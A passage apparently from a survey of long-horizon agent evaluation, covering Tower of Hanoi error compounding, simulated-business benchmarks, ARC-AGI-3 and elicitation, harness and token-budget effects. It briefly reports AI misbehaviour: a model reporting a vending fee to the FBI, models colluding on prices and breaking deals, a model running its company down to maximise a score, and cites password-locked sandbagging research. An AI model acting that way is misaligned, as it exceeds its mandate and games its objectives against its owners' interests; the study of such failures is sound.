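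The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. They mostly failed River Crossing once there were three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and Checkers Jumping once there were four checkers a side, which takes 24. Near the point of collapse they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Adding an algorithm to the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping made little difference.

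The compounding formula shows how the Hanoi collapse could occur in a model that knows the method perfectly:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% step accuracy | Success at 99.9% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a steady rate of slips looks like a sudden breakdown when plotted against the number of disks. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves a ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time. In the recorded errors, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100 in ten-disk puzzles and around move 40 or 50 in eight-disk puzzles. This roughly matches what a model with about 99% step accuracy would produce, since it would make its first mistake at move 100 on average.

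Shojaee and colleagues reject the idea that randomly sampling tokens causes the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it had solved 18.2% of puzzles that size. This is good evidence against random sampling as the main cause, but not against compounding errors, because a model that always picks the most likely token can still get one move in a hundred wrong.

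Compounding explains failures in River Crossing much less well. Independent slips would reduce success over 11 moves to 5% only if models got each move right about 76% of the time. Models that fail this often probably have trouble finding moves that satisfy the rules, which is a weakness in planning.

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and objected to the tests themselves. Claude Opus wrote most of it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later called the reply a joke full of errors, but some of its objections are still sound.

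The clearest case is River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the original study still marked models wrong for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a revised version, noting that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway.

Lawsen also blames limits on output length. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. The limit could explain failures on the largest puzzles, and the revised study leaves out those with more than 12 disks, but by Lawsen's own figures it cannot explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen suggests that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it was doing so. But cutting an answer short is different from making an illegal move, and the simulator found wrong moves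 well before the end of the solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position the model had last reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward.

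On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini did far better than the models in the original study. It had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs to move in the four-person boat. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where very few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty therefore did not simply grow with the number of moves, and not every reasoning model of the time showed the early collapse in River Crossing.

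Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Several wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a precise success rate. Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks more generally why anyone should judge a language model without the tools that products such as ChatGPT give it. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so allowing tools would show little about whether a model can reason through the steps.

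The program is a good answer for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but it isn't evidence about execution, because the computer makes the moves. It does show that the models could produce a correct method, perhaps from memory, so their Hanoi failures are unlikely to come from lacking one. That would also explain why supplying the Hanoi algorithm hardly helped. The algorithm supplied for Checkers Jumping is harder to interpret because it works by trying moves and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still had to search for a solution.

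Part of the original claim is still correct. Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long sequences of moves, even well within their output limits, and some of them failed a short River Crossing puzzle. But the results do not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning. By the end of 2025, newer models were writing valid plans of more than 500 steps for the planning competition tasks.

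### Testing execution alone

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test execution alone. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the evaluator names one or more words, and the model must look up their values and add them to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the total after those two words is 57. Because the evaluator chooses the words and the prompt supplies their values, the model has nothing to plan or recall from training, so any wrong total is an error of execution.

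With one word per turn and no reasoning, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge. Models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Keeping a running total was harder, and combining it with the lookups was harder still.

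In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model all the words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, could not add up more than six words. The results for four reasoning models are below. The last column uses the compounding formula to convert each result into the error rate the model would have if its errors were independent and permanent.

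| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, yet GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini could. Numbers do not strictly have to be added in order, so the researchers repeated the test with products of 2×2 matrices and found a similar benefit from reasoning.

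These models are several generations old, but newer ones still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs for three-dimensional scenes in which one physical event sets off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high with 13 steps as it did on short tasks. The decline was much smaller when the same model worked in the Codex CLI harness. Unlike the dictionary task, this benchmark does not test execution separately from planning, so planning may account for some of the decline.

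### When earlier errors cause later ones

In the dictionary task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew. The cause could be the length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen proportion of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

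Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they did worse the more errors it contained. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue a text plausibly tends to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models were no less prone to it.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models tested. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Another is that the harness deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they worked out each update from scratch. Telling models to check their earlier answers helped much less, because the checking used up tokens and introduced new mistakes.

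Self-conditioning cannot lower the score on a test that requires a flawless run, because the first error already fails the test. It matters in tasks where the model could otherwise recover from an early mistake. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because an agent may also repeat a mistake for reasons other than having seen it before.

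An early error can also make the final result wrong without making any later step less accurate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table or a wrong assumption and produce work that is consistent but wrong. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, reproduced a simple version of this with Qwen3-8B, run without reasoning. The model processed a series of records and numbered each one. Partway through, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

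### Comparing runs with and without help

An evaluator can use the same kind of intervention to locate a failure by running the task several times with the plan supplied, several times with the state supplied, and several times with neither.

| What the evaluator supplies | Tower of Hanoi | Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | A rule that determines each move | A finished itinerary to book |
| The state | The true position of the disks before each move | An accurate list of bookings and money spent before each action |
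| Neither | The rules, the starting position and the goal | The traveller's request |

If the agent books a supplied itinerary correctly but fails when given only the request, it has trouble planning. If it succeeds when given a list of the bookings it has already made, it can plan but loses track of what it has done. If neither the itinerary nor the list is enough alone, the evaluator should supply both. Any remaining failures come from single steps, such as entering the wrong date.

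The published Hanoi results cover most of these conditions. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested still failed when given the method, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the position. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave both to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and it solved a 20-disk puzzle with all 1,048,575 moves correct.

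That system also discarded suspicious answers and accepted a move only when it led every alternative by three votes. If a model is wrong once in a thousand steps and its errors are independent, this voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The result is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because of these safeguards and because the models were different. An evaluator who wants to know why a particular model fails has to run all the conditions on that model.

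It helps to ask the model for the resulting state as well as the action. Pushkin and Abbé did this with o4-mini and could tell a badly chosen move from a badly updated board. Most errors in Checkers Jumping came from updating the board, while most in the Tower of Hanoi came from choosing the move, even though the prompt contained the strategy.

The evaluator can also measure the accuracy of each step from a correct state, multiply the results, and compare the product with the success rate of whole runs. If whole runs succeed less often, something about the longer run, such as accumulated text or a lost state, is making the steps harder. If they succeed more often, the agent is probably repairing some of its errors.

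Supplied text can cause failures. In Serval's experiments, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps under normal conditions, but irrelevant text before each record made it miscount in every run. Evaluators can test whether the content of the help made the difference by adding runs with neutral text of the same length. A supplied plan can also mislead the scorer, because an agent that departs from it may have found another valid solution. If the Lisbon agent books a different hotel from the one in the itinerary, the evaluator should check whether the trip still meets the request before counting the change as a slip.

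## Testing agents in simulated environments over long runs

To test how agents cope when conditions change and some actions cannot be undone, evaluators build simulated worlds, often small businesses, and let an agent run one for hundreds of turns. A player can plan every move in the Tower of Hanoi in advance, because the disks stay where the player puts them. But when an agent books a trip, the last cheap seat may sell while it compares hotels, and it cannot start again after paying for a non-refundable flight.

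Agents in these simulations can't see some information, such as which clients will cheat. Consequences are delayed, so an agent may learn only after weeks that it ordered too much stock. Some mistakes can't be undone, especially those that lead to bankruptcy. The record of events also becomes too long for the model's context, the text it can read at one time.

Researchers usually describe such a world as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to

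sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ),

where T is the rule by which the world changes, sometimes with an element of chance. In classical planning, the agent knows both the state and the rule. Here it has to work them out from its observations.

In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues distinguish between the number of steps a task needs, the amount of text a model can read at once, and whether the system keeps information from one step to the next. A model with a small context window can complete a long task if its harness preserves good notes.

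### Choices in building a test world

The starting state should be the same for every model and free of facts that a model could remember from training. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to invent an entire football league. The agent runs one club for 20 simulated years, and every club picks its first squad from the same invented players on the same budget. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims for realism instead, with a world built from six months of sales at 99 real vending machines. But the researchers set the customers' price sensitivity themselves and did not check it against data.

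The actions available to an agent determine which skills the test requires. In AutoVend, ordering stock takes one command, but putting it on a shelf requires a visit that costs 35 yuan, so an agent that tops up machines too often loses money. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a software company for 500 days and lets it write programs that combine 34 tools, so the score partly depends on programming skill. The benchmark mostly avoids using a language model to play the people the agent deals with, because a simulated supplier may reward promises that no real supplier would believe.

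The evaluator then decides what the agent sees and remembers. In FM-Bench, nobody knows a player's true ability, and each scout's estimates have a permanent bias. Every decision point starts a new conversation, so the agent's plans carry over only if it writes them in its notebook. If the harness summarised the history instead, the score would partly measure the quality of those summaries.

Evaluators can limit the length of a run by simulated time or by number of messages. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so agents that used fewer messages per day ran their business for more simulated days. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 222 days, while the one human player reached 67, which makes their final totals hard to compare.

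Like τ-bench, most of these tests score the end state, such as the money in the bank on the last day. This is simple but ignores most of the run. In CEO-BENCH, GPT-5.5 built up $6.58 million in cash, yet its best completed run ended with $33,000. The final figure alone does not show that the company had ever prospered. An end-state score can also reward an agent for running the business down. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million, the second-best result. That strategy is sensible under the rules but would not suit an owner who wanted the company to last.

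A progress score gives credit for intermediate results. FM-Bench adds points for honours in every season, so a strong finish cannot make up for 15 poor years. But partial progress may be worthless. An agent that books the Lisbon flight but no hotel has done half the task and left the traveller worse off. Chen and colleagues observe that a final result becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, which is a good reason to report progress alongside the end state.

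Finally, scores need a baseline for comparison. Human baselines are expensive, so they usually involve few people or little playing time. Vending-Bench used one person, who played for five hours. FM-Bench used six first-time players. Four of them failed to last the 20 years, and the best ranked at the bottom of the 15 models. A short program that follows a fixed rule is a much cheaper baseline.

### YC-Bench: a startup for a year

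*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) gives an agent $200,000, eight employees and a year to run a startup. The agent earns money by completing tasks for six clients. For each task, it assigns employees, starts the work and moves the clock to the next event. If it misses a deadline, it pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised fee. Each completed task raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it. Under the default settings, payroll starts at about $47,000 a month on average, so an agent that did nothing would go bankrupt within about five months.

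Completing a client's tasks builds trust with that client, which can halve the work in its later tasks, but slightly erodes trust with the others. About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer good fees, then at least triple the work once the agent has accepted, so the agent almost always misses the deadline. The agent can identify these clients only from a pattern of failures. Because it sees only its last 20 turns, it has to record that pattern in a scratchpad, a notes file that the harness shows it on every turn.

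The researchers tested 12 models with three seeds each. A seed is a number the program uses to generate a particular world. The table shows average final funds from He, Jain and colleagues' leaderboard and inference costs from their paper.

| Model | Average final funds | Inference cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | $86.07 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | $7.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.00 million | $23.08 |
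| Kimi-K2.5 | $409,000 | $1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | $1.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $203,000 | $0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $138,000 | $1.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $104,000 | $18.06 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | $91,000 | $1.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,000 | $7.36 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $39,000 | $0.41 |
| Grok 4.20 | $25,000 | $5.03 |

According to the paper, only the top three models consistently finished above their starting capital. GLM-5 came within 5% of Opus at about an eleventh of the cost.

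Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. The three leading models learned to refuse work from these clients, accepting it at a quarter of the next-best model's rate. In two thirds of all runs, the scratchpad contained no names of clients to avoid.

On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a team could meet a deadline and a rule to do one task at a time, but on turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven tasks at once over the run, and 41% of its failed tasks would have succeeded with the whole staff assigned. Grok 4.20 noted that its money was running out, then took a task from a client whose tasks it had always failed. Gemini 3 Flash made almost no notes and repeated the same four commands every turn. It failed all 12 tasks it accepted from dishonest clients but earned enough from other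 clients to survive. Even Opus once accepted a task from a client on its own blacklist.

He, Jain and colleagues interpret these cases as failures at different points between noticing a problem, recording it and acting on the record. The prompt may also have contributed, because it instructed every model to repeat a fixed loop of commands each turn and to run several tasks at once when possible. Gemini's routine and Sonnet's overloading both resemble following those instructions, while Opus wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time.

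The paper also calls scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. Writing more often is not enough, since Sonnet made 4.6 entries per 100 turns to GLM-5's 2.7 but finished with less than a tenth as much money as GLM-5. Better models may write more useful notes.

Three seeds are enough to show a large gap between models. The leading three models had no bankruptcies in nine runs and averaged more than twice as much as any other model, and the differences between models were similar in each world. But three seeds cannot establish that Opus is better than GLM-5. Their averages differ by only $60,000, while one Opus run ended with $750,000 and the other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. Surviving three runs also doesn't prove that a model is safe from bankruptcy, since a model that failed in half of all worlds would survive three in a row one time in eight. For four of the models,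 the paper and the leaderboard differ by one bankruptcy, which is enough to change the rate from one third to two thirds.

### Vending-Bench: recovering from a small mistake

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the testing company Andon Labs, simulated a business in which each step is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds wholesalers through web search, orders by email, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine and sets prices. A run used about 25 million tokens, but the model could see only the latest 30,000 and any notes it looked up.

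Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the human player. But it made money in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. o3-mini averaged $907 but made money in four runs.

Most of the breakdowns began on the morning of a delivery date given in a supplier's email. The model told the second agent to stock the machine before the goods had arrived, so the attempt failed. A person would have checked again later. In its worst run, Sonnet declared the business failed and closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages of its worst run describing its commands in ordinary text instead of issuing them. Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email,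 restocked the machine and made some sales.

A full memory does not explain these failures well. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory had filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. The models that He, Jain and colleagues tested with longer histories also got worse beyond 20 or 30 turns.

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but this figure does not come from a person playing. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished highest,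 averaging $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Competition lowers what each machine can earn, so the result cannot be compared directly with the $63,000 estimate.

The newer models in AutoVend had no comparable collapses, and all 15 runs finished above their starting capital. The models made smaller mistakes but sometimes repeated them. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash ordered four restocks of four units each when the warehouse held only three. It corrected the mistake at once, then issued the same four impossible orders on day 168. Shi and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often models repeat mistakes in this way.

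### ARC-AGI-3: finding out the goal

The prompt states the goal in the business simulations, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the agent receives no instructions. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 reserved for a competition.

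The score compares the agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. If the human baseline for level l is hₗ actions and the agent finishes in aₗ, the level earns

Sₗ = min(1.15, (hₗ / aₗ)²).

An agent that takes 40 actions on a level where the baseline is 20 earns 25% for that level. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, with a maximum of 100%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, because unfinished levels earn no credit.

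Squaring heavily penalizes careless exploration, but as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, only actions in the game count, however long the agent computes between them. An agent can therefore write its own copy of the game and try out moves there without having them counted. Tycho, a system that can build such a copy, scored 100% on the public games in July 2026 for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

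Scores on the games that the organisers withhold rose very quickly in 2026. In spring, ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. A level can earn up to 115%, so a model can score 100% overall without matching human efficiency on every level. Smaller models remain far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82%.

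An agent's success depends partly on its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. In a harness that also preserves its reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%, at a lower reasoning setting and a lower cost. Many of its losses in the simpler harness were therefore probably due to forgetting earlier work rather than an inability to discover the goal.

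YC-Bench mainly tests whether an agent keeps to a strategy. Opus identified the dishonest clients by about turn 25, and its result depended largely on whether it kept refusing them. Vending-Bench puts more weight on recovery, because one late delivery can decide the rest of the run. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can discover a goal, but only one set by a game designer. These abilities overlap, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash more than tripled its money in AutoVend, while the October version of the model scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. None of these scores distinguishes poor play from goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given.

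### What a simple rule can earn

In AutoVend, an agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 days. Each of the five models that Shi and colleagues tested more than doubled its money on average. Doing so doesn't require a plan for the full 180 days, because a fixed rule without one did better than four of the five models. The rule estimates demand from the past 30 days of sales, restocks every week and tries small changes in price.

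A profit that such a rule can match is therefore little evidence of planning, since it may only show that the simulated market is easy to profit in. The total also combines separate skills. GPT-6.1 Sol earned the most money despite having by far the worst prices, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best prices and the least waste but left its machines empty a quarter of the time.

| Benchmark | Starting money | Simple rule | Best model | Models above the rule |
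|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVend | 40,000 yuan | 211,000 yuan | 309,000 yuan (GPT-6.1 Sol, average) | 1 of 5 |
| CEO-BENCH | $1 million | $15.8 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best run) | 0 of 16 |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | $0 | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average) | 12 of 12 |

How well a model compares with a fixed rule depends on the rule chosen. The rule in YC-Bench always takes the best-paid task and assigns everyone to it, which leads it to accept dishonest clients' offers. It went bankrupt in all three worlds, so beating it shows little. A rule that dropped any client after two failures would be a fairer comparison.

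CEO-BENCH has the reverse problem, because Chen, Narasimhan and Liu searched over many settings of their rule and reported the best one, whereas each model had to find its strategy during a single run. The comparison shows that fixed prices and a few well-chosen groups of customers can earn $15.8 million, but not that a newcomer with a simple rule would have beaten the models.

Using several rules avoids some of this dependence. In FM-Bench, Wang, Gao and colleagues ran scripts that acted at random, did nothing or followed sensible management rules, and seven of the nine runs ended early. All 15 models lasted the full 20 years, so survival takes some skill. Another script, which could read the players' hidden abilities, scored 95.5, compared with 90.9 for Claude Fable 5, the best model. A better strategy with the same knowledge could score higher, so 95.5 is not an upper limit.

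## Choosing prompts, tools and budgets

Before the Lisbon agent makes its first search, the evaluator has chosen how to word the request, how long the model may reason, which tools and harness it gets, how many tokens it may use and how many times it may try. Elicitation means making these choices to bring out as much of a model's ability as possible.

A model that books the trip correctly can do so under those conditions, but one that fails might still succeed with a different setup. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt would make it do so. To show that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator would have to rule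 out every reasonable prompt, including ones nobody has thought of.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets on a test and the score it would have gotten with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, but an evaluator can vary one choice at a time and see how much the score changes.

### Wording, reasoning and tools

*τ*-bench, the test with simulated airline and shop customers, comes with four ways of running an agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried all four with three models on 15 shop tasks, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o solved 67% of the tasks with the standard tool-calling setup and 40% with a ReAct prompt, a drop of four tasks. The ReAct prompt was the worst choice for all three models. Adding worked examples widened the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from one task to three, but with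 so few tasks and attempts, that change could easily be chance.

The amount of reasoning a model is allowed can matter far more than the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.2 got almost none of the DeepPlanning itineraries right with its reasoning switched off. However, more reasoning does not always improve accuracy, which reportedly peaks at about 16,000 reasoning tokens per call on at least one test of expert knowledge.

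The effect of a tool depends on how much of the tested work it does. If a program prints every move of the Tower of Hanoi, the model doesn't have to execute the solution itself. The Lisbon agent needs a flight search to succeed, but a search tool that returned the cheapest valid package would do all the planning for it.

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared several ways to improve GPT-4's performance on 195 tasks, ranging from small programming jobs to web research. The base model, with a worked example in its prompt, completed 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's instruction-tuned version completed 30% by June 2023 in the same simple harness. METR then rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%, a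 gain within the margin of error.

OpenAI's training thus made a much larger difference than METR's additions did. METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the text predictor, so a better prompt might have reduced the measured effect of training. METR also found that attempts at elicitation can reduce performance. With the same model, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, two popular harnesses of the time, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness.

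### Harness and memory

AI companies put a lot of work into harnesses for their own models, so a general-purpose harness might understate what those models can do. To check this, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Anthropic's Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in both OpenAI's Codex and Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model can finish at a set success rate.

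METR resampled its results many times to see how stable the differences were. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. These results may be partly because people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

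The choice of harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra did far better when the harness preserved its reasoning between steps. The two results are compatible because METR's harnesses probably all gave the models what they needed for the tasks, so extra features added little. The weaker ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning that the model was using.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Scores for one model in different harnesses typically spanned 15.6 percentage points, while scores for different models in one harness typically spanned 12.0. When a team later resubmitted the same model and harness, the results typically differed by 5.4 points. Teams chose their own pairings and some worked harder than others, so these spreads do not isolate the effect of the harness.

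The average effect of a harness can hide large effects on particular models and tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that harness choice explained less than 1% of the variation in safety benchmark scores on average. But changing the harness moved a DeepSeek model's score by as much as 47.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

If a harness raised every model's score equally, it would not affect their ranking. The difficulty is that a harness can suit one model better than another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this matters from about 30,000 runs of 54 models on nine benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

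R = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MH)/h + σ²(e)/(t·h)].

Here σ²(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, σ²(MT) measures how far different models do well on different tasks, and σ²(MH) how far they do well in different harnesses. The remaining variation is σ²(e), and t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. As t grows, the two terms that contain it shrink towards zero, but σ²(MH)/h stays where it is. Reliability therefore cannot rise above

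σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MH)/h],

however many tasks the evaluator adds.

Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994 on the nine benchmarks. Rankings of the models alone had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have added at most 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability more, from about 0.44 to 0.75.

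Most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are rough. On a web-browsing test, the agreement between model rankings from different harnesses was estimated at 0.15, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. Chen and colleagues count separating the effects of model and harness among the field's most consequential open measurement problems. Hardy and colleagues have shown how to estimate these effects, but precise estimates will require running many more models in many more harnesses.

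Long tasks need memory more than any other part of the harness. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of their harness to test them, but had to leave memory on throughout because without it the agent overflowed its context or lost track of its work and could not finish. In tests like this, evaluators would learn little about the model by scoring it without memory.

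### Budgets and repeated attempts

An agent that runs out of tokens partway through a task might have solved it with a larger budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the context filled up, the harness replaced older material with a summary written by the model.

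The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and a run counted as solved if any of them was right. In half of the runs the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only acknowledged the answer. The researchers also calculated the effect of dividing the same total budget among ten shorter, independent runs.

The table shows averages over the six models. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge, HealthBench tests medical advice, and the other two test software work.

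| Benchmark | Usual budget → larger budget, in tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |
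| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |

A larger budget can bring only a small gain either because the task benefits little from more tokens or because the usual budget was already large. HealthBench is an example of the first, since performance hardly improved even when the budget grew more than 600-fold. SWE-Bench Pro is an example of the second. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figures are based on only 12 problems.

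The token budget matters most for long tasks. On software and hacking tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. On its hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon (the length of task, measured in a skilled person's time, that they complete with 80% success) from about 2 hours to about 14. In earlier hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score. Steady gains like these don't show where improvement will stop, so an evaluator has to keep raising the budget until the score levels off or report the score as a lower bound.

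Some benchmarks limit elapsed time instead of tokens. This makes sense if a user needs an answer within an hour, but the score then also depends on how quickly the provider's servers respond.

Splitting the budget into ten short runs helped most on questions that a model can answer without a long investigation. On the software tests and FrontierMath, a tenth of the budget was too little for much of the work, and ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budgets. Three of the newest models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. These models seem to make better use of a long run than earlier models did.

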